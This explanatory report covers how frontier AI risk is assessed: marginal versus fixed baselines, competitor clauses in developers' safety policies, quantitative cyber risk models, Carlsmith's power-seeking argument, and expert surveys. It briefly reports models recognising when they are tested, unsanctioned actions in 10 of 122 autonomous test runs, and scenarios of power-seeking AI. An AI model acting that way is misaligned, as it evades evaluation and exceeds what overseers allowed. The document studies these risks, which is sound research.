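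Comparing a model with its predecessor is easier, because the developer has both and can test them on the same tasks. Williams and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 assessment of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier one. This kind of comparison measures only the change between one developer's last two models, and leaves out the developer's earlier progress and its rivals' progress.

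A developer can reduce this weakness by comparing each model with the last one it analysed in full, instead of the last one it released. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* does this. It requires the company to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Several small upgrades can therefore add up to a change that requires a new analysis, although Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

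A comparison with competitors' models measures the risk one release adds to the market, so it hides the risk from models already available. The result also depends on which rival models the developer includes. Koessler and colleagues, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, see a particular danger in counting models that rivals have not yet released. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

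Comparing a model with unaided human performance shows how skilled it is, for instance whether it does better or worse than a trained virologist. Measuring added risk also requires an estimate of how many would-be attackers lack that skill. The result depends heavily on the people tested, and Kevin Wei and colleagues argued in 2025 that human baselines in AI evaluation are often too weak and too poorly documented to support the conclusions drawn from them. Small samples are one reason. If five of ten experts pass a test, the 95 per cent confidence interval for experts in general runs from about 19 to 81 per cent, so a model that passes 40 per cent of the time could be far better or far worse than experts.

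*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, recommends that developers with a human baseline report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also report what resources participants could use and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three model reports from spring 2025 against the whole standard and found that developers supplied many of the recommended details inconsistently and left a few out of all three reports.

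### How small steps add up

Alaga and Chen, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide comparison points into two groups. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. Amazon's policy, for example, is ambiguous. It asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and "existing tools, such as internet search", and Williams and colleagues point out that existing tools might include other companies' models.

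Each model in a series can look safe when measured against a post-AI baseline, even as their combined risk becomes unacceptable. If the risk of some attack starts at 10 expected deaths a year and each new model raises it by 10 per cent, the risk after n models is 10 × 1.1ⁿ expected deaths a year.

| Models released | Total expected deaths a year | Added by the latest model | Added since the start |
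|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 1.0 (10%) | 1.0 (10%) |
| 4 | 14.6 | 1.3 (10%) | 4.6 (46%) |
| 8 | 21.4 | 1.9 (10%) | 11.4 (114%) |
| 20 | 67.3 | 6.1 (10%) | 57.3 (573%) |

By the eighth model the risk has more than doubled, and after the twentieth it is about 6.7 times its original level. Developers who measure from the previous model report a 10 per cent increase every time. If they reported deaths instead of percentages, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, readers would see that each increase was larger than the last. But the developer of the twentieth model would still report about 6 extra deaths a year, and only the fixed baseline in the last column would show all 57 that AI had added.

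The industry's own forum worries about "risk creep", in which accepted risk rises as each new model is compared with those already on the market. Open models make this harder to reverse because a developer can't recall downloaded weights, so each open release permanently raises a market baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls judging each open release against the last one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, users can later weaken an open model's protections through further training, so developers should decide in advance which changes will trigger a new evaluation.

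A cap on each step would not prevent the problem. *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can satisfy any cap by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace, and that every additional developer adds its own steps. If ten companies each add 1 per cent a month, the risk doubles in about seven months, although no company reports more than 1 per cent. The post mentions limiting the rate of increase instead. That limit would have to cover all companies together, because otherwise each new company would add its own allowance.

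Real risks may not compound like this, because the risks from similar models overlap and defences can improve between releases. The example shows that developers using a moving baseline could miss risk growing by 10 per cent with each model, not that risk is actually growing at that rate.

Developers do not have to choose between the two measurements, because

added since the start = added by earlier models + added by this model.

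The twentieth developer could report both 51.2 and 6.1 expected deaths, so that readers would see its own contribution and the total. Alaga and Chen make a less demanding request, that developers say which type of baseline they use and disclose more about the factors that affect risk. They also recommend that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high, which would be much harder because no single company controls the total.

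### Competitor clauses in company policies

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of them referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Meta's test was the most permissive in principle. Under its framework of February 2025, a model reached the critical level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies each released a model that could enable the same attack, neither model would meet that condition, because the other would still be available. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the test in practice. Microsoft used a less permissive test, considering how much a model helped beyond what current tools,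 including open-weight models, already offered.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but kept a provision that lets it adjust security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the company a lower score on risk tolerance because the September version still lets it justify deployment by comparison with competitors.

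OpenAI and Anthropic were the only two companies to justify their clauses in any detail. They argued that strict safeguards on one model reduce total risk very little if a rival's equally dangerous model lacks them. To rely on this argument, Williams and colleagues explain, a company must establish three things:

1. The rival's model has crossed the relevant capability threshold. This is difficult even for a company's own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards while it was still working out whether the model required them.
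2. The rival's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and different techniques may work equally well, so outsiders can easily underestimate a rival's protection.
3. Relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. For misuse, this requires that attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both.

The third condition is the least likely to hold. Safeguards on a popular chatbot may still stop an attacker who has never heard of a rival's open model or can't run it. Harm from accidents grows with the number of users. If a safeguard prevents one serious injury per million users, removing it from a product with 50 million users causes 50 more serious injuries, however careless the rival is.

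Companies' frameworks do not explain how they would make these checks. Joint testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025, could help with the first check. Williams and colleagues examined the wording of policies and describe no case of a company relaxing safeguards under such a clause. The rewrite of OpenAI's framework may also change its clause.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to reduce its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever other companies did, with an exception if a rival was less careful. Version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

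An appendix sets out when Anthropic will delay development or deployment of "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their overall risk reduction. The appendix requires no delay if a close competitor is careless, which is when the choice between a fixed and a moving baseline matters most. The Frontier Model Forum recorded in 2025 that Anthropic had promised to remain more conservative than any such competitor, but the new appendix contains no equivalent promise.

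Instead, if Anthropic considers the industry's absolute risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, version 3.0 requires it to publish what it knows about its rivals' capabilities and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe the benefits of continuing and its efforts to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Anthropic must also analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and acknowledge when it is significant, even if the company's own contribution is small. This could show readers both the marginal and the absolute risk, provided the analysis is specific enough to compare with other companies' reports.

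Later versions keep these rules. In Version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic made explicit that it may pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, which Anthropic (2026) says had always been true. Version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request an external review of a risk report. In the July version, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the appendix does not cover. These include the case of a careless competitor, but the decision is left to Anthropic.

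### The case for a moving baseline

If attackers know about a free model that gives dangerous instructions and can easily use it, a filter that blocks the same instructions in a second model prevents no attacks, but it costs money and frustrates legitimate researchers. A fixed baseline would still require the filter, and would put careful developers at a disadvantage if their rivals ignored the baseline. Anthropic uses this reasoning to defend version 3.0. It argues that a developer that paused alone could make the world less safe, because companies with weaker protections would set the pace and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

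GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies this collective action problem as the company's main justification for the rewrite. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *responsible scaling policy v3*, adds that earlier versions always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

The argument is sound for a single safeguard whose removal would change nothing, but it treats other companies' behaviour as fixed. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as accounting for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks may be unavoidable for one company, but a government can regulate all the companies at once. A marginal figure can therefore help a developer decide whether a filter is worthwhile and still mislead a government about whether to accept the industry's combined risk. Williams and colleagues also note that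 a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, so the competitive disadvantage may be smaller than companies fear.

*marginal risk is bs* objects to the use of marginal risk on moral grounds. It argues that if a laboratory were so careless that it had a 1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic each month, discovering a second, equally careless laboratory would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. Williams and colleagues report, however, that people in biosecurity occasionally do consider the added risk of one more laboratory relatively low when several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories operate under strict regulation, and AI developers do not.

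The post's author concedes in the discussion below it that marginal risk tracks a developer's share of the total better when risks are small. If three developers each carry an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total is just under 3 per cent, and removing one developer lowers it by almost 1 point, or about a third. In the earlier example, where each developer carried an 80 per cent risk, removing one lowered the total by only 3.2 points, so marginal risk is most misleading when risks are large.

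Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. But some jurisdictions hold all the owners liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they caused together. The same reasoning might apply to a developer that relaxed its safeguards because a rival had none.

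The Frontier Model Forum suggests a compromise in which developers commit to standards at least as strict as the current ecosystem baseline and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. This would keep any company from falling far behind the rest if the baseline meant typical practice, but if it meant the weakest practice, one careless developer could lower the standard for everyone.

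European transport regulators avoid this with a moving baseline. Under the GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Every model in the 10 per cent example would fail this test if regulators applied it to total risk. The standard can only become stricter as technology improves.

The rule works well in transport partly because a new train usually replaces an old one. It would transfer most easily to organisations that replace an existing process with an AI system. For these cases, *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the new system directly with the process it replaces, because the correct answers needed to measure either one's absolute performance are often unavailable. General-purpose models, however, mostly add to what is already available, and old open models remain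 in circulation after safer ones appear. A regulator that required only that each new model be no more dangerous than the last could end up with twenty equally dangerous models on the market. To prevent that, it would have to apply the rule to the models' combined risk.

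## How test results are turned into probabilities of harm

Tests measure what an AI model can do, but every figure for marginal risk is the difference between two amounts of expected harm, which no test measures directly. Cybench, for example, is a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) made up of 40 hacking puzzles. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 per cent of them and Claude 4.5 about 60 per cent. A criminal gang that switched to the newer model might do three times as much damage, ten times as much, or no more than before. The switch would change little if the gang already employed people who could solve such puzzles, but the newer model could greatly increase harm if a lack of that skill had kept thousands of would-be criminals from hacking.

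*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, concluded that benchmarks are most useful for showing whether a capability exists. Participants worried that the best models now get top scores on many benchmarks, that some models can recognise when they are being tested, and that developers report results selectively. Better tests would reduce these problems, but even a perfect test of a model would leave out attackers and defences, which also affect harm. To include them, analysts build a risk model, a chain of steps from an AI capability to harm with a probability or quantity for each step.

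### Building a risk model

The analyst first chooses a scenario. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the non-profit SaferAI, a scenario consists of an actor, a target and a type of attack. Standard lists of these for cybersecurity give 560 combinations, many of them implausible, since amateur hackers rarely attack well-guarded military systems. SaferAI's analysts used past incidents and expert advice to choose nine. They then estimated four quantities for each:

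expected yearly harm = N × A × P × D

N is the number of actors who attempt the attack, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. The analyst multiplies these to get the expected damage per year, once with the AI system and once without it. The following example uses invented numbers for gangs that lock companies' computers and demand payment.

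| Factor | Without the model | With the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs attempting attacks (N) | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per gang per year (A) | 5 | 6 | × 1.2 |
| Chance of success (P) | 4% | 6% | × 1.5 |
| Damage per success (D) | $2.0 million | $2.5 million | × 1.25 |
| Expected yearly harm | $40 million | $108 million | × 2.7 |

The harm nearly triples because the increases multiply, even though no factor rises by more than half. A study that measured only the chance of success would show just a 1.5-fold effect.

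The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. If a gang gets into a company's network 40 per cent of the time, avoids detection 20 per cent of the time and disables enough computers 50 per cent of the time, its chance of success is 4 per cent. Each figure is conditional, meaning it applies only to attempts that have got through the earlier steps. If a gang has two independent ways of completing a step, the analyst multiplies their chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1. For example, if tricking an employee works 25 per cent of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 20 per cent of the time, the chance of getting in by at least one route is 1 − (0.75 × 0.80), or 40 per cent.

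Breaking the attack into steps shows where AI could make the most difference. A step that already succeeds 85 per cent of the time can improve by less than a fifth, so SaferAI didn't ask its experts to estimate the effect of AI on such steps. A step that succeeds 5 per cent of the time could improve up to twentyfold, and a defender with a limited budget would want to identify it.

The estimate can account for safeguards with one more factor, the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the model. In the example, the model adds $68 million of expected harm a year. If safeguards keep three-quarters of the gangs from using it, the added harm falls to $17 million and the total to $57 million. This assumes that the gangs who get past the safeguards are typical. If they are the most skilled, who also do the most damage, the residual risk is higher. Murray and colleagues describe this factor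 but left it out of their estimates because reports at the time indicated that determined attackers could bypass the safeguards on even the leading models.

### How uncertainty in each factor widens the result

The example uses exact numbers, but an analyst would have a range for each factor. SaferAI combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of results. The next table applies the same idea to the $108 million estimate. In each row, the analyst is 90 per cent sure that every factor lies within the stated multiple of its central value.

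| Uncertainty in each factor | 90% range for harm if errors are independent | 90% range if all errors go the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times higher or lower | $48 million to $243 million | $21 million to $547 million |
| 2 times higher or lower | $27 million to $432 million | $6.8 million to $1.7 billion |
| 3 times higher or lower | $12 million to $972 million | $1.3 million to $8.7 billion |

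Threefold uncertainty is modest for an estimate of the number of criminals in a secretive business. Four factors with that much uncertainty give a range whose top is 81 times its bottom, even when the errors partly cancel. Errors common to both worlds don't change the ratio of harm between them. For example, if both columns of the first table count twice as many gangs as really exist, the harm still rises 2.7-fold, but the true added harm is $34 million, not $68 million.

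The last column of the uncertainty table is an extreme case, but assuming the factors are independent is also unrealistic. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. More people will also attempt an attack if it becomes more likely to succeed. Most current risk models leave out such links, including the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, which omits correlation between the stages of an attack. This is partly because of the work involved, since five factors have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten factors have 45.

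*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes modeling the links between steps with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. For instance, an attacker's skill could be a cause of success at several steps. The method does not require a record of past catastrophes, which makes it attractive for AI. But someone still has to supply the probabilities, and a yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 of them. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it is hard to use for modeling attackers and defenders who react to each other.

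Wide uncertainty also raises the average. In the threefold row of the table, the middle estimate is still $108 million, but the mean of the independent simulations is about $264 million if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The mean is higher because harm can exceed the middle estimate by hundreds of millions of dollars but can't fall more than $108 million below it. An analyst who becomes more confident will therefore report a lower expected harm, even if their best guess for every factor stays the same.

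The same expected harm can also come with very different chances of catastrophe. Suppose attacks on large companies cost $100 million on average. If the costs follow an exponential distribution, in which very large losses are extremely rare, the chance that a given attack costs more than $1 billion is about 0.005 per cent. If they follow a Pareto distribution with the same average and an exponent of 1.5, which gives far more weight to extreme losses, the chance is about 0.6 per cent, more than a hundred times higher. SaferAI's method relies on expert estimates of average damage, so it probably underestimates risk where losses are this uneven. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends modelling extreme losses separately.

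### Methods from nuclear power

Well before anyone needed to do it for AI, engineers worked out how to estimate the chance of accidents that had never happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. It used fault trees, which start from an accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. It also used event trees, which start from a fault, such as a loss of power, and work forward through the success or failure of each safety system. This approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, works for reactors because engineers know roughly how often pumps and valves fail.

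Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why probabilistic risk assessment does not transfer directly to AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour can change with further training or a new release. They compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. An AI system could also fail in ways its designers never listed, unlike a valve, which can only stick open, stick shut or leak.

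Their version therefore gives up precise probabilities. Assessors work systematically through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how each might lead to harm, work backwards from possible harms to the features that would enable them, and write down their assumptions. They then rate the severity and likelihood of each harm in broad bands. A workbook combines the results into a report card for the whole system.

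For likelihood, the method uses a short chain:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse).

If an assessor places these three probabilities in the bands 10 to 100 per cent, 1 to 10 per cent, and 0.1 to 1 per cent, their product could be anything from one in a million to one in a thousand. The assessor could not tell whether the system met a regulator's limit of one in 100,000. The bands still show the uncertainty, and they are precise enough to separate risks that differ by several orders of magnitude.

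The method's main advantage is its coverage. Many assessments concentrate on a few familiar dangers, and any danger they don't examine has no effect on their results. But a systematic search produces very many possible harms, and SaferAI's analysts, who prefer a few detailed scenarios, think choosing among them could be overwhelming.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

SaferAI's project has gone furthest in quantifying the steps of an attack. Its nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. After estimating the harm without AI, the analysts asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. For instance, they asked how likely a criminal group would be to develop the software it needed if it had full access to a model that could solve one particular puzzle but nothing harder. Repeating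 the question for increasingly difficult puzzles produces a curve that analysts can use to make an estimate for a future model from its score.

Nine cybersecurity specialists answered these questions for one scenario, an extortion attack on small and medium-sized companies. Each had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. Because this took a long time, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented experts and supply the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

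The results indicated that the best AI systems of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and that harm would be much greater with a model that could solve every task in the benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others mainly from a higher chance of success or greater damage.

For the scenario that both assessed, the human specialists and the simulated experts gave similar probabilities, within 6 per cent on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. These quantities are multiplied together, so if three were each 70 per cent lower, the total would be 97 per cent lower. The human specialists' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. Their estimates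 also spread further apart for more capable models, which a regulator would most want to know about.

Estimated harm was lower with AI in two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and extortion of large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the original estimates of harm without AI, and narrower ranges lower the mean. Some of the apparent reduction therefore came from how they expressed uncertainty.

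Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their risk models leave out how defenders would respond to AI, and the benchmark scores they used for the best systems are a year old. To test whether expert review catches errors, they secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging for the estimates without AI, where experts can draw on experience. But the test involved only one reviewer and three altered numbers, and nobody has comparable experience of AI models that do not exist yet.

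Estimates that are too uncertain to base decisions on can still be useful, because later evidence may contradict them. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in losses from some kind of attack, but losses measured the same way over time stay flat, the modelers have to reconsider their assumptions.

### Catastrophes that nobody has described

All of these methods start from a list of scenarios, and the worst outcome might not be on it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central difficulty in estimating catastrophic harm from AI. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on past events covers just the first group, so it gives a probability of zero to any kind of catastrophe that has never occurred.

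Under one proposal, teams of writers would regularly produce detailed scenarios, insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each would be, and decision-makers would combine the results. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 the US government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction.

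The underlying mathematics comes from insurance. The total loss X over a period t is the sum of the losses from however many events occur:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of events and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, events arrive at random at a constant average rate. If a scenario has a rate of 0.1 per cent a year and an average loss of $200 billion, it contributes $200 million to expected yearly loss, and the chance of it happening at least once in ten years is about 1 per cent. A constant rate is a poor assumption for a technology that changes every few months, and the paper also extends its model to risks that emerge or evolve over time.

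The proposal separates the writers from the underwriters, so that people who have spent weeks developing a scenario do not also decide how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues argue that this would curb excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because an implausible story would receive a low probability once its author had to spell out every step. But the added detail could also make estimates too high, since people often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though each detail makes it less likely to happen exactly as told.

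The terrorism exercise is also a better precedent for estimating the damage from an AI catastrophe than for estimating its probability. In the exercise, insurers assume that the bomb has gone off and estimate the losses. Underwriters have long experience of estimating damage to buildings and businesses, but they have no claims history from which to estimate how often an AI catastrophe will occur, and people disagree most about that number.

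The method also makes assessments hard to compare. Suppose a team writes three scenarios, each with a 0.2 per cent chance in a year, and reports a total of about 0.6 per cent. The following year it adds ten more, each with a 0.05 per cent chance, and reports about 1.1 per cent. The estimate has nearly doubled although the AI systems are the same. Readers could compare two organisations' totals only if both used the same list of scenarios, or at least published their lists. Jackson and colleagues say that current risk models in general may give only a lower bound on risk because they omit so many scenarios.

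### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Loss of control has no historical record from which to take a starting probability. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) instead estimated the existential risk from it by dividing the argument for such a catastrophe into premises about the period to 2070. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith wrote the report for the foundation Open Philanthropy but presented the estimate as his own rough view, not the foundation's.

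| Premise | Probability, given those above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that have advanced skills, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
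| Some of those in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Small changes to the probabilities of the premises can produce a revision of that size. Raising every probability in the table by ten points, with the last one capped at 100 per cent, would make the product about 13 per cent, while lowering each by ten points would make it 1.6 per cent. Carlsmith gave a range from 0.1 to 40 per cent and said that he held the numbers very lightly.

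Critics suspected the draft of committing what some of them call the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying many probabilities tends to give a small result, so they argued that the method almost automatically makes an outcome look unlikely. One commenter thought that a catastrophe by 2070 was close to what he would expect if current trends continued, and found it strange that a careful study would conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it would not happen.

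A simplified example shows how the error can arise. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that controlling advanced AI is hard or easy. A catastrophe requires three things to go wrong. Each has a 90 per cent chance of going wrong if control is hard and a 10 per cent chance if it is easy, so each seems to have a 50 per cent chance overall. Multiplying the three 50 per cent chances gives 12.5 per cent, but the correct answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, which is 36.5 per cent. If the first thing goes wrong, control is probably hard, so the chance that the second goes wrong is 82 per cent. If the second also goes wrong, the chance for the third is 89 per cent. Multiplying 50, 82 and 89 per cent gives the correct answer. An analyst who considers the premises one at a time can easily use 50 per cent for all three by mistake.

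The chain can also miss risk because a catastrophe might happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith replied that he did not think such cases made up more than about half of the risk. If that is right, counting them would at most double his figure. He also restated the argument with fewer premises in an appendix, and pointed out that an analyst who refuses to divide a claim into steps may overlook how many things must happen for it to come true.

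Another commenter observed that good forecasters often divide questions in this way because people tend to overestimate the chance that a tense situation will lead to a dramatic event. Dividing a question can also push the answer up, since an analyst could list six things that might each prevent a catastrophe, underestimate the chance of each, and conclude that disaster is likely. The objection is therefore a good reason to check each conditional probability and to try the argument in more than one form, but it does not show that 5 per cent was too low. The larger weakness is that all six numbers are one person's judgement, and no experiment available at the time could have settled any of them.

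### What trials, tests and incidents can supply

Experiments can replace judgement for some steps of a risk model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group. Such a trial is better evidence about practical help than a written test, because a person who can get correct instructions from a chatbot may still be unable to carry them out.

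The percentages represent only four people in one group and five in the other. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet to about 7 in favour of AI, so the trial does not rule out that AI doubles the success rate. The trial also tested models that developers have since replaced with much more capable ones.

A larger trial with current models would still not yield a probability of catastrophe. It would help estimate P in the formula for expected harm, but only for one type of actor and only for the laboratory part of the work. It would not show how many people want to cause a pandemic, how often they would try, whether they could complete the other steps, or how many people would die. The volunteers also had no reason to hide their work and did not intend to hurt anyone.

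Tests of how AI systems behave when acting autonomously have the same limits. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent, under the tasks and conditions that the testers chose. To estimate yearly harm from this rate, an analyst would need to know how many comparable runs take place in ordinary use, whether the rate is the same there, and how often an unsanctioned action causes serious damage before someone stops it. If there were a million such runs a year and the rate were the same, there would be about 82,000 unsanctioned actions. The test provides no information about how many of these would lead to a severe incident. If one in a million did, the expected number of incidents would be 0.08 a year, and if one in 10,000 did, it would be 8.

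Records of real incidents are closer to actual harm, but they are incomplete. Victims often keep attacks secret, and attackers seldom publicise their failures, so analysts cannot easily calculate a success rate. Investigators may know that an attack happened without knowing whether AI helped. According to Jackson and colleagues, the usual registers of software vulnerabilities do not record AI's contribution even when other sources have confirmed it. As AI becomes part of ordinary computer work, analysts will also have more trouble finding recent attacks that did not involve it, so they may need more trials with volunteers to estimate the baseline.

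The missing data make risk models hard to check as well as to build. Insurers can check a flood model against decades of floods, but there are no past AI catastrophes to check a model against. Analysts can still vary each input to see how much the answer changes, and they can build several models with different structures. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models and compare this with weather forecasting, where meteorologists combine models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Models of AI catastrophe have no record of past predictions to weight them by. If several models agree, it may be because they are right or because they share the same assumptions.

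Agreement between models is more useful for choosing between safeguards. One model might estimate yearly harm at $50 million and another at $500 million, while both find that restricting access would prevent more harm than training company staff. A developer could act on that ranking without knowing which total was correct. But a regulator could not use the two models to enforce a yearly limit of $100 million, because the system would pass under one and fail under the other.

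## What expert surveys and forecasting panels have found

When researchers lack data and have no risk model they trust, they can use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking people for probabilities. Studies of AI catastrophe have used one-off surveys, Delphi studies and forecasting tournaments. Their results include a 0.0001 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2030 and a 21.5 per cent chance that one kind of AI risk causes a catastrophe by about the same date. These estimates differ partly because the respondents disagree and partly because they answered very different questions.

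### How the designs work

In a one-off survey, each person answers once, without hearing from the others. Researchers can reach thousands of people this way, and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the average. Averaging doesn't correct mistakes that most respondents share, which the wording of a question can cause. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Opinions can also change quickly. In a similar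 survey in 2022, the date for the question about tasks was 2060 rather than 2047.

In a Delphi study, feedback between rounds helps participants who misread a definition correct the mistake, and anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. But the feedback may draw people towards the average whether or not the average is right. Nobody scores the answers, so participants gain nothing from being accurate.

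The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 rewarded accuracy and good written explanations, and participants discussed their forecasts in teams. Forecasts about 2100 were difficult to reward, so the Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict what the other participants will say and earn more if they come close. According to Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the Institute, people who do well at this also tend to make better short-range forecasts. It is unknown whether they make better long-range ones.

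Neither surveys nor forecasting panels can control who agrees to take part. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51 per cent of the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months discussing human extinction may well take it more seriously than their colleagues do.

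Self-selection can have a much larger effect when people choose to attend an event on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience gave an average probability of 50.5 per cent before the discussion. AI researchers had averaged 16.2 per cent on a similar question in 2023. The wording, answer format and date also differed, so the gap does not reflect self-selection alone.

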